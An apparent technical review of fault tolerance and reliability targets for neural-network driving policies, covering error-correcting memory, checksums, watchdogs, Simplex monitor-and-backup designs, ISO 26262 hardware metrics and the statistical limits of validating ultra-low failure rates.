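*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared image classifiers that differed in settings, structure, training method or data. The more their training differed, the less their errors overlapped. Combining two classifiers that were each about 76.5% accurate could raise accuracy to 83.4%, although the two must still have shared many errors.

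Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If driving policies behave similarly, their failures could overlap more as they improve.

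Neither study tested a policy that controls a vehicle, where a brief disagreement may do no harm and a shared mistake can grow over several seconds. A team that wants to rely on two policies has to count their joint failures directly. If each policy fails in one scenario in 10,000, independent policies would fail together about once in 100 million scenarios, which is too rare to measure in most simulators. A strong overlap is easier to detect, since two policies that shared half of their failures would fail together about once in 20,000 scenarios.

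## Detecting faults and keeping control

Comparing two policies' outputs cannot reveal a fault they share, so a controller needs other checks as well. Each common check misses faults that another can catch, so designers usually combine several. The controller also needs a safe action to take when a check fails.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. With four data bits, one check might cover bits 1, 2 and 4, another bits 1, 3 and 4, and another bits 2, 3 and 4. If bit 3 flips, the last two checks fail. Only bit 3 belongs to exactly those two groups, so the memory can flip it back. The same method would correct the error from the stuck cell that turned a gap of 40 metres into 104, each time the car read the value.

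If bits 1 and 2 both flip, the same two checks fail, and the memory would wrongly change bit 3. A further check over the whole block prevents this by showing that an even number of bits has flipped. The memory then reports an uncorrectable error. But three flips can look like one, so the memory may deliver wrong data without a warning.

*GPUThor* (2026) describes the error-correcting code that protects memory on NVIDIA's workstation graphics processors, which takes two bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25%. On one generation of these chips, an uncorrectable error stops every running program. This keeps the driving policy from using the corrupted value, but it also leaves the car without a policy until the chip is reset.

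Such losses may be more common than silent errors. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), uncorrectable memory errors interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run 72 times, or about once per 295,000 chip-hours, compared with six known interruptions from silent data corruption.

Memory protection also does not guard against arithmetic errors. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out that when a chip's multiplication circuits produce a wrong sum, the chip stores that sum in protected memory as though it were correct.

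### Repeating the computation

Two processors that run the same program can detect bad arithmetic by comparing their results, but the comparison doesn't show which result is right. With three processors, two can outvote the third.

In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) injected bit flips into Autoware running on a small battery-powered vehicle's computer. Without protection, 46.5% of the faults changed the final command to the vehicle. Using three copies of the computer reduced that to zero, but raised the power draw from 175 to 473 watts and shortened the driving time per charge from 7.74 to 5.59 hours.

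Running every program twice on one computer needs no extra hardware, but it raised the response time from 164 to 347 milliseconds, and 11.7% of the faults still changed the command. This check can miss a permanent fault, because a circuit that always multiplies wrongly may give the same wrong answer both times. It also doesn't detect a wrong sensor reading or a software bug that both runs share.

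### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying its inputs by matrices of weights, and a checksum can test a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 1 and 2, and three outputs:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3 & 1 & 4\\ 2 & 5 & 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}7 & 11 & 6\end{bmatrix}$$

Each row of weights adds up to 8, so the outputs should add up to $1 \times 8 + 2 \times 8 = 24$, and they do. If a fault turns the 11 into 15, the sum becomes 28, which is 4 too high.

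*V-ABFT* (2026) explains how another checksum can locate the error. This checksum multiplies each output by its position and adds the results, which should give $7 + 2 \times 11 + 3 \times 6 = 47$. The faulty outputs give 55, which is 8 too high. Dividing 8 by the error of 4 gives 2, so the second output is wrong, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

The repair assumes at most one error per row, but *Syndrome Decoding* warns that a single physical fault can put several errors in the same row. The checksum also needs some tolerance for rounding, so it misses small errors. The check can catch weights that change after training if the program stores the row sums when training ends, but not if it recalculates them from the damaged weights, because those sums will match the damaged outputs.

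For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, the basic check adds 64 multiplications to the layer's 4,096, or about 1.6%. The overhead is higher in practice, partly because the check reads more data from memory. *FT-Transformer* (2025) measured an average overhead of 10.5% for checksums in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and 62.5% for duplication in a separate comparison. To save time, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) checks only selected layers, on the grounds that later layers often correct errors from the unchecked ones.

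### Watchdog timers and range checks

A checksum doesn't help if the program has stopped running. A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts the computer unless the program resets it regularly. It needs only a simple circuit to detect crashes, hangs and late results, but it misses a wrong acceleration command that arrives on time.

The program must not reset the timer automatically, because a fault can stop one part of the program while another keeps running. In the design described in *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018), the last task in each control cycle checks the cycle number stored next to the command and resets the timer only if that number is current. This prevents an old command from being mistaken for a new one.

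Range checks look for values that a healthy network would not contain. In the 2021 study of a grid world and a simulated drone, Wan and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest values in each layer after training and widened both limits by 10%. When a value later fell outside these limits, the program skipped the operations that used it. For a weight, this amounts to replacing it with zero, which is usually close to the correct value because most weights are small.

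With bit flips in the weights, the check doubled the agent's success rate in the grid world and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%, compared with the same faults without the check. It added less than 3% to the running time and needed no extra bits in memory, partly because it ignored the fractional part of each number.

A range check misses errors that stay inside the limits. In the earlier 8-bit example, the largest weight was 0.5 and one bit flip turned 0.012 into −0.49. Limits of −0.55 and 0.55 would miss that error, though they would catch the floating-point weight that jumped to $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

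### Uneven protection

Since the protections differ so much in overhead, it makes sense to use the heavier ones only where lighter ones fail. Wan and colleagues (2024) call this vulnerability-adaptive protection (VAP).

In one study of Autoware, the perception and localisation programs took 127 of the total 164 milliseconds but tolerated faults fairly well, because new readings and filtering removed many errors. Planning and control took only 37 milliseconds and were much more fragile. One of the last programs before the brakes and steering ran in less than a tenth of a millisecond, but faults in it changed the command 80.2% of the time.

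VAP therefore protects perception and localisation only with a software check for sudden jumps in their outputs. When the check finds a jump, VAP repeats the calculation or substitutes a recent average. This check would protect the brakes poorly, because an emergency stop also produces a sudden jump. When the researchers used it throughout Autoware, false alarms caused 97.3% of the failures in that same fragile program. VAP instead runs planning and control on duplicated hardware and saves their incoming messages so that a faulty program can run again.

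| Protection for the whole system | Faults that changed the command | Response time | Extra energy for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 164 ms | – |
| Checks for sudden jumps | 24.2% | 245 ms | 33% |
| Every program run twice | 11.7% | 347 ms | 75% |
| Three computers | 0% | 164 ms | 170% |
| Duplicate computers that return to a saved state | 0% | 610 ms | 92% |
| VAP | 0% | 173 ms | 4% |

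VAP adds 9 milliseconds of delay, during which the vehicle travels about 5 centimetres at its usual 5.6 m/s. At 30 m/s it would travel 27 centimetres, compared with 5.5 metres during the delay from running every program twice and more than 13 metres during the delay from returning to a saved state. On a simulated drone, VAP reduced the share of failed missions from 12.2% to zero and raised the response time from 871 to 897 milliseconds.

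VAP caught every fault in one set of experiments, but Wan and colleagues assumed that the memory was already protected and injected only brief bit flips, so the results don't cover permanent faults. Wan and colleagues also suggest that VAP can satisfy the strictest integrity level in ISO 26262, but these experiments don't establish a failure rate.

The method also relies on separate programs for perception and planning. A policy that turns camera images directly into commands doesn't have these, but designers could give extra protection to its last layer, since the last layer was the most vulnerable one in the simulated drone. A layer that turns 64 units into one acceleration has only 64 weights, so a car could calculate it three times with very little extra computation. Nobody appears to have tested this on a driving policy.

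### Failures that two channels share

Suppose a car has two control channels, each of which fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the chance that both channels fail within the same hour would be:

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

But some causes, such as the loss of a common power supply, disable both channels. If 5% of each channel's failures are shared in this way, both fail together at a rate of:

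$$0.05 \times 10^{-5} = 5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

The shared part is about 5,000 times as large as the independent part, so adding the second channel makes dangerous failures 20 times rarer rather than 100,000 times. Engineers who want to improve on this should mostly look for shared causes, because reducing the shared part from 5% to 1% would make double failures about five times rarer, even if neither channel became more reliable.

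The figure of $10^{-10}$ also assumes that somebody detects and repairs the first failure within the hour. If a failed channel can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, the average rate of independent double failures rises to about $10^{-7}$ per hour.

The 5% is an example, and the true share depends on the design. When both channels run identical weights, the share is 100% for unsafe decisions, because both respond to the same readings in the same way. If the policy makes a dangerous decision once in 100,000 hours, two copies make it together just as often. Differently trained policies may share fewer failures, but the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect their failures to be independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) concludes that the channels should use different algorithms or sensors, not just different processors.

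### An untrusted controller and a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture deliberately makes the channels different. It has an untrusted controller that normally drives, a monitor that tracks the vehicle's state, and a simple backup that designers can verify. When the state comes too close to danger, the monitor switches control to the backup. The car with a policy, a shield and a fallback already has this structure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aviation example, Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

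The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced an upright pendulum with a small neural network and a conventional backup. They described the pendulum's angles and speeds with a vector $x$, and calculated a matrix $P$ such that the backup should recover from any state where:

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

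The monitor switches to the backup when this number reaches 1, and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. Without the gap between the two thresholds, control might switch back and forth many times a second. Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save time, relying instead on their cautious estimate of the region.

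Simplex protects against a bad decision by the network, whatever its cause. Whether the network learned the wrong response or a particle flipped a bit in one of its weights, the monitor switches to the backup controller when the pendulum starts to tip. The same backup can therefore handle nominal failures and some functional ones.

A design that runs the untrusted controller, the monitor and the backup on one computer cannot handle a crash of that computer. Jagtap and colleagues note that several early designs ran all three on the same processor and operating system. Suppose the operating system in a car built this way crashes while the learned policy is accelerating towards a slower vehicle. The policy and the monitor stop running, and the backup cannot run either, although it could still bring the car to safety. The motor may meanwhile continue with the last command it received. *Restart-Based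 Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the safety guarantee requires the monitor and the backup to run correctly in every control cycle.

### Separate hardware for the backup

The System-Level Simplex in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) runs the trusted monitor and backup on a dedicated unit instead of the shared computer. *S3A* (2012) identifies this unit as an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The FPGA keeps running if the main processor or its operating system crashes.

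Bak and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum, which withstood injected faults in the controller software and the operating system. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker. In the industrial case study *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking, which searches a design's possible states for violations, to help verify the switching logic. He then generated the hardware description from the verified version.

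Cores on the same chip may not be isolated enough from each other. Jagtap and colleagues warn that a fault in a core with the highest privileges can disturb the power and clock settings of the whole chip, and they think full isolation requires two boards.

They propose a cheaper method for cases where the hardware is reliable. A single computer runs all three parts, and a watchdog restarts everything after a software crash. The actuators repeat the last command during the restart, so the monitor may approve a command only if the vehicle would stay safe while repeating it. Suppose a restart takes 2 seconds, a control cycle takes 0.1 seconds, and the car is approaching its leader at 3 m/s. If the monitor approves an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², the gap could shrink by 9.6 metres before the computer can brake. For some vehicles, a restart takes so long that no command is safe to repeat until it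 finishes.

Separate hardware doesn't protect against everything either. If the backup reads the same faulty distance sensor as the policy, it will use the same wrong distance. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can also change a system's dynamics so much that the backup engineers originally verified no longer works, and they add a monitor and a backup designed to tolerate such changes. For example, if weak brakes slow a car at 2.25 m/s² instead of 3, it needs 200 metres to stop from 30 m/s, not 150. A monitor still set for 150 metres will switch to the backup too late.

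### Simplex for learned controllers

Simplex suits learned controllers because it doesn't require a proof about the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends it as a complement to testing and verification, especially where complete verification is still infeasible.

Nesti and colleagues run the network and the trusted parts on one chip, in two virtual machines that a small supervising program keeps apart. In the pendulum experiment, the trusted side checks every 2 milliseconds that the pendulum is recoverable and that the network has sent a new command, which catches both bad control and a stalled network. But the timing was tight. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds allowed.

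They also tested a wheeled rover whose network had learned to drive along corridors by reinforcement learning. The trusted side limits the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the trusted side triggered the stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The speed limits took effect in the bends, and the rover still finished the course without hitting anything.

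The virtual machines keep many software faults from spreading, but they depend on the same chip and power supply. On the rover, even the trusted side ran a reduced version of Linux and needed two processor cores, far from the small, verified backup that Simplex calls for. Both sides also used the same laser distance sensor.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, extended Simplex to a policy that keeps learning after deployment. They call the policy the student and the verified backup the teacher. When the student approaches the edge of the safe region, the teacher takes over for a fixed time, and the program replaces the unsafe actions in the student's training data with the teacher's. This lets the student learn from its mistakes, whereas a post-posed shield may prevent such learning. Student and teacher run in parallel, so the teacher's command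 is ready when it takes over. Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated balancing task and a real four-legged robot.

A monitor detects only the problems that its rules describe. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) monitored a simulated car's pedestrian detector with a rule that anyone within 30 metres must be detected with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, the detector broke its safety requirement 31 times without any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network confidently misclassified a pedestrian, for example as a statue, which the rule did not cover. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, a result compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

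### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Once a monitor finds a fault, the right response depends on whether the system has a safe state to enter. A factory robot can often cut its power and stand still. Engineers call such a system fail-safe. An aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it keeps some minimum level of control despite the fault.

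A car is somewhere between the two. It can stop, but braking from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds, and it must steer throughout. As the Wuhan outage showed, stopping in a traffic lane can also put passengers in danger. The car therefore has to be fail-operational at least until it reaches a safe place.

Many vehicles already have several computers with spare capacity. In *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems*, Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues present a design that lets one computer take over the essential work of another that fails, perhaps after suspending something unimportant such as entertainment. A small switching unit sends each computer a challenge and waits for the right response. The unit also controls access to the actuators, so its own failure would be serious, and the researchers propose building it in triplicate.

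The prototype ran a control cycle every 4 milliseconds. It detected a failed computer, activated the fallback and restored the stored values within 5 milliseconds. This approach handles the complete failure of one computer, but not an isolated wrong result from a computer that otherwise works. It also assumes that the other computer keeps working for the seconds or minutes the emergency lasts.

### How quickly the car must react

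The time available depends on the traffic. In the car-following example, suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 48 metres behind a leader travelling at 27 m/s. Its main computer crashes, and the motor keeps accelerating the car at 1.5 m/s². A backup on separate hardware can brake at 3 m/s². Detection takes 0.1 seconds (one missed command), switching takes 0.005 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, for a total reaction time of 0.305 seconds.

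If the leader starts braking at 3 m/s² at the moment of the crash, the distances are:

- The car travels 9.2 metres during the reaction time and speeds up to about 30.5 m/s.
- It then needs 154.6 metres to stop, for a total of 163.8 metres.
- The leader stops after 121.5 metres.

The car therefore uses up 42.3 of its 48 metres and stops 5.7 metres behind the leader. Slower reactions give different results:

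| Response to the crash | Reaction time | Gap used if the leader holds its speed | Gap used if the leader brakes to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup takes over after one missed command | 0.305 s | 3.0 m | 42.3 m |
| Backup takes over after three missed commands | 0.505 s | 4.1 m | 51.5 m |
| Main computer restarts in 2 seconds | 2.3 s | 17.8 m | 138 m |

All three responses are fast enough when the leader holds a steady speed, because the car can take up to 4.7 seconds to react, but it has only 0.43 seconds when the leader brakes. Waiting for three missed commands would reduce false alarms from brief communication delays, but it would cause a collision if the leader were braking.

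Switching is the smallest part of the delay, so faster switching would hardly help. Limiting what the motor does while the computer sends nothing would help more. If the motor held the car's speed steady instead of accelerating, the car would have 0.65 seconds to react. A backup that could brake at 4 m/s² would increase the time to about 1.3 seconds even if the motor still accelerated, though the driver behind would then have to brake harder too.

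## How failure-rate targets are set and checked

Backups fail too, so engineers must decide how often dangerous failures may happen and how to show that a design stays within that limit. For random hardware faults, they have an established method that multiplies a few measurable numbers. This method works poorly for software bugs and for a policy's decisions, and engineers disagree about what should replace it.

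### Integrity levels and FIT

Engineers measure the rates of rare failures in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion hours, so 10 FIT is $10^{-8}$ per hour. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would together have about four failures a year.

A safety integrity level grades how dependable a protective function has to be. In IEC 61508, the grade depends on the rate of dangerous failures that people can accept. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed and won approval for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It lists the IEC bands for functions that work continuously. Level 1 allows $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows 1 to 10 FIT (failures per billion hours).

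ISO 26262 has levels A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers find the level in a table, from the severity of the possible injuries, the car's exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. The level then determines which methods they should use to write and test the software, and which numerical targets the hardware should meet. The chip maker Infineon lists these hardware targets from the 2018 edition:

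| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Dangerous hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Under 100 FIT |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Under 100 FIT |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Under 10 FIT |

The single-point metric is the share of the safety-related fault rate that comes from faults that cannot cause a dangerous failure alone, either because they are harmless or because a check handles them. The latent metric covers faults that have no effect until a second fault occurs, such as a broken error-correction circuit that no longer repairs flipped bits. At level D, no more than 10% of the remaining fault rate may stay hidden.

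The values people usually quote for level D are therefore right, but less binding than they sound. Infineon's tables label them a "possible source" for a project's targets, and In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* notes that the standard also allows other methods.

Texas Instruments (2021) published failure rates for a chip that connects a car's computer to the in-vehicle network. Its safety-related faults total 19.08 FIT, including 3.67 FIT from faults that could cause a dangerous failure. The single-point metric is therefore $1 - 3.67/19.08$, or about 81%. A carmaker using the chip at level D would need further checks elsewhere, such as a receiver that detects missing messages.

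### The two parts of the hazard rate

Hardware targets cover only part of the danger. The total rate of hazards is:

$$\lambda_{\text{hazard}} = \lambda_{\text{no fault}} + \lambda_{\text{fault}}$$

Random hardware faults add this much to the second term:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \, d_i \, (1 - c_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the raw rate of one type of fault, and $d_i$ is the share of those faults that are dangerous. The diagnostic coverage $c_i$ is the share of dangerous faults that the built-in checks detect in time.

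Raw hardware fault rates come from tests on chips and from records of parts in use. To find the share of faults that are dangerous, engineers can inject faults into the trained policy. They should repeat this after retraining because the new weights may respond differently. Injecting faults with the safety checks switched on gives the coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults the checks catch. Software bugs also belong in the second term, which covers faults, but they are systematic and have no such raw rate. Evidence for the first term, which covers unsafe decisions made without a fault, has to come from driving, simulation or proof.

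The two terms together must stay within one limit, such as the earlier target of one death per billion hours of driving. If one dangerous hardware failure in ten killed somebody, a car with 10 FIT of such failures would use up the whole allowance, leaving none for deaths caused by its policy's bad decisions.

### A budget for the weights in memory

A policy with ten million 8-bit weights occupies 80 megabits. At an illustrative 500 FIT per megabit, its memory has 40,000 FIT of raw upsets, or one flipped bit every 25,000 hours. If 1% of the flips are dangerous, 400 FIT remain, and the checks must catch 97.5% of them to reach the limit for level D:

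$$40{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.975) = 10 \text{ FIT}$$

The 1% is also illustrative. In its safety calculations, Texas Instruments assumes by default that half of transient memory faults are safe. If half the flips were dangerous, the checks would have to catch 99.95%. That default is probably too cautious for a policy's weights, since most flips in the fault-injection experiments did little harm. However, those experiments did not measure how many flipped weights would endanger a car.

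The network's size matters as much as the dangerous share. The table uses 500 FIT per megabit throughout and allots each memory the full 10 FIT.

| Weights in memory | Raw upsets | Coverage needed if 1% are dangerous | Coverage needed if 50% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 of 32 bits (between the hidden layers of the traffic-smoothing controller) | 197 FIT | None | 90% |
| 10 million of 8 bits | 40,000 FIT | 97.5% | 99.95% |
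| 7 billion of 8 bits (a vision-language-action model) | 28 million FIT | 99.996% | 99.99993% |

Error-correcting memory repairs single flips, so the harder cases depend mainly on how often several bits in one block flip together.

The percentage targets can be misleading here. If 1% of flips are dangerous and the car has no checks, the other 99% are harmless. The memory with ten million weights then meets the single-point target for level D, even though its rate of dangerous failures is 40 times the limit.

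The 10 FIT limit applies to the entire electronic system, as the chip maker Renesas points out, so one memory should not use all of it. The network chip from Texas Instruments would account for 3.67 FIT, unless other parts of the car caught some of its failures. That would leave 6.33 FIT for the memory and everything else, so the memory's checks would have to catch at least 98.4% of the dangerous flips. If the memory's share were 1 FIT, they would have to catch 99.75%.

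Engineers can check such a budget without waiting for a failure that occurs once in 100 million hours, because each factor in it is large enough to measure in a reasonable time. A thousand of these memories running for a thousand hours would produce about 40 upsets. Injecting 12,000 random flips would produce about 120 dangerous ones, and if the checks caught them all, the engineers could be 95% confident that coverage was above 97.5%.

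### Thirty billion miles

A policy's decisions don't split into factors like these, because its developers don't know beforehand which situations will make it act wrongly or how often those situations will occur in traffic. The obvious alternative is to drive the car and count its accidents.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a short lemma about how much driving this takes. If an accident has probability $p$ in each hour, with $p$ below 0.1, and the car drives for $1/p$ independent hours, the chance of seeing no accident is:

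$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

A car that very rarely has accidents has about a 37% chance of having none over a period in which one is expected on average. A clean record of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish the car from one that never has accidents.

A target of $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour means an average of one death per billion hours, or per 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. If all 3,871 cars in Waymo's construction-zone recall drove day and night, they would need about 29 years to cover that distance. Showing that the target is met with the usual 95% confidence would require roughly three times as many hours without a death.

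The difficulty comes from how strict the target is. The same cars could drive a million hours in 11 days, so it is feasible to test whether a policy is about as safe as a human driver, provided that the miles are representative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a company could collect its miles on empty roads. They also argue that testing must start again after a change to even one line of the planning code, because the change may have introduced a new failure.

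Counting safety-driver interventions gives more data than counting accidents, since near-accidents are more common. But near-accidents may not predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most. A simulator could accumulate test miles faster, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it as hard to validate as the driving policy. It may predict one policy's accident rate very accurately but fail on the next policy, whose odd manoeuvre confuses human drivers, because nobody modelled how they would react.

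### The same problem in aircraft software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar argument about aircraft. If a system has a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

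Programmers can try to shorten the test by recording how the failure rate drops as they remove bugs, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. According to the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. Later bugs take longer to find because they cause failures less often.

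Voting among separately written versions doesn't remove the problem. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in ten billion hours. But if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

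Butler and Finelli saw two options, accepting less strict requirements or giving up on establishing reliability by experiment, and liked neither. They wrote about conventional programs, but their testing argument depends only on inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and earlier evidence might make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much it can help. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is:

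$$R(t) = \left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ represent what the engineer believed before the test. With no prior belief, the formula becomes $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A thousand hours without failure then give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 0.1% chance of another million. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million more without failure. The engineer must have believed before the test that the system had nearly an even chance of lasting a million hours.

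A good development process could support such a belief, but its record is usually too short. If a method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8% chance of failing. This calculation also assumes that every project is equally similar to the last, which is optimistic for a policy trained on new data.

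Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shift to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results are correct. They also distinguished evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it contains no faults. Proofs and careful reviews provide mostly the second kind.

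This distinction could suit a learned policy with a small shield. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action in one in 10,000 dangerous situations, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the shield's design contains any mistake. A perfect shield never lets an unsafe action through, so on healthy hardware the chance that both the policy and the shield fail in a given situation is at most one in a million. But the 1% is a judgement, and if the shield does have a flaw, the chance that both fail could be as high as one in 10,000 in every car that uses it.

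### Splitting the system into parts

Hardware budgets work because engineers can multiply several moderate numbers, and a designer can try to arrange the same for perception and decisions. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

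$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, 100 times as much data as the design requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use similar reasoning for sensing and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can support the target of $10^{-9}$. For decisions, they replace statistical testing with their formal rules.

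The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If dense fog blinded two sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the real failure rate would be at least nine times the estimate, yet a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures. They also recommend training the sensors' networks on separate data. A single policy that turns camera images directly into commands has no separate sensor networks to measure in this way.

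Their framework applies this reasoning to one dangerous scenario at a time:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \times p_{\text{behaviour}} \times p_{\text{collision}} \times p_{\text{injury}}$$

In one example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. A car that fails to react always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. Limiting deaths from this scenario to one per billion hours means the car can fail to react in at most five of every ten million encounters. Checking that directly would take about two million successful trials, so the design needs redundant sensors.

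The developers then estimate the remaining risk by simulating the whole system and compare it with the risk from human drivers. BMW's system has an easier task than a robotaxi because it works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Its approval is good evidence that regulators will accept a statistical argument, but weaker evidence that such an argument would work for driving in general.

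Werling and colleagues' framework includes failure rates for random hardware faults and for limited performance, but not for software bugs. It controls bugs through the development methods that ISO 26262 prescribes. They write that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically.

### Whether an AI component can have a failure rate

Some engineers object to assigning failure rates to AI components at all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods built on random failures suit physical parts, whereas software and AI fail because of their design. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and harder still for AI. Such measurements would also reveal little about the design mistakes that cause the failures.

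A systematic failure can have a rate, because the situations that trigger it arise more or less at random. If a policy mishandles every closed ramp of a certain kind, and a car meets one every 10,000 hours on average, the policy fails at that rate. Butler and Finelli accept this for ordinary software and dispute only that testing can establish extremely low rates.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a way to estimate a network's failure rate. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the network's error rate in each, and averages these rates, weighting each by how often inputs from that cell occur. Suppose there are only two cells, and a pedestrian detector errs on one image in a million in dry weather and one in a thousand in heavy rain. If 1% of images show heavy rain, the overall rate is about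 11 errors per million images. In a city where 10% do, the same network's rate is about 101 per million.

The paper combines the cell estimates as if they were independent, an assumption it acknowledges is hard to justify in practice. It also lists two unsolved problems: estimating how often each kind of input occurs from sparse data, and choosing which of the enormous number of cells to test.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that software built with machine learning should not be treated like classical software, and considers whether engineers can adapt probabilistic safety assessment to it. The paper describes its answer as work in progress.

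The dispute is older than modern AI. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described respected engineers who thought that assigning probabilities to design faults wasted resources and tempted people to delude themselves. Others defended certifying systems without proof of a $10^{-9}$ failure rate because such proof is so difficult to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagree about which methods make accidents rarer, and that nobody can settle that question without probabilities.

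According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for level 4 software, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini also found no agreement on what following a given level's practices proves about the finished system. Following every practice for level 4 therefore does not show that the software fails fewer than ten times in a billion hours.

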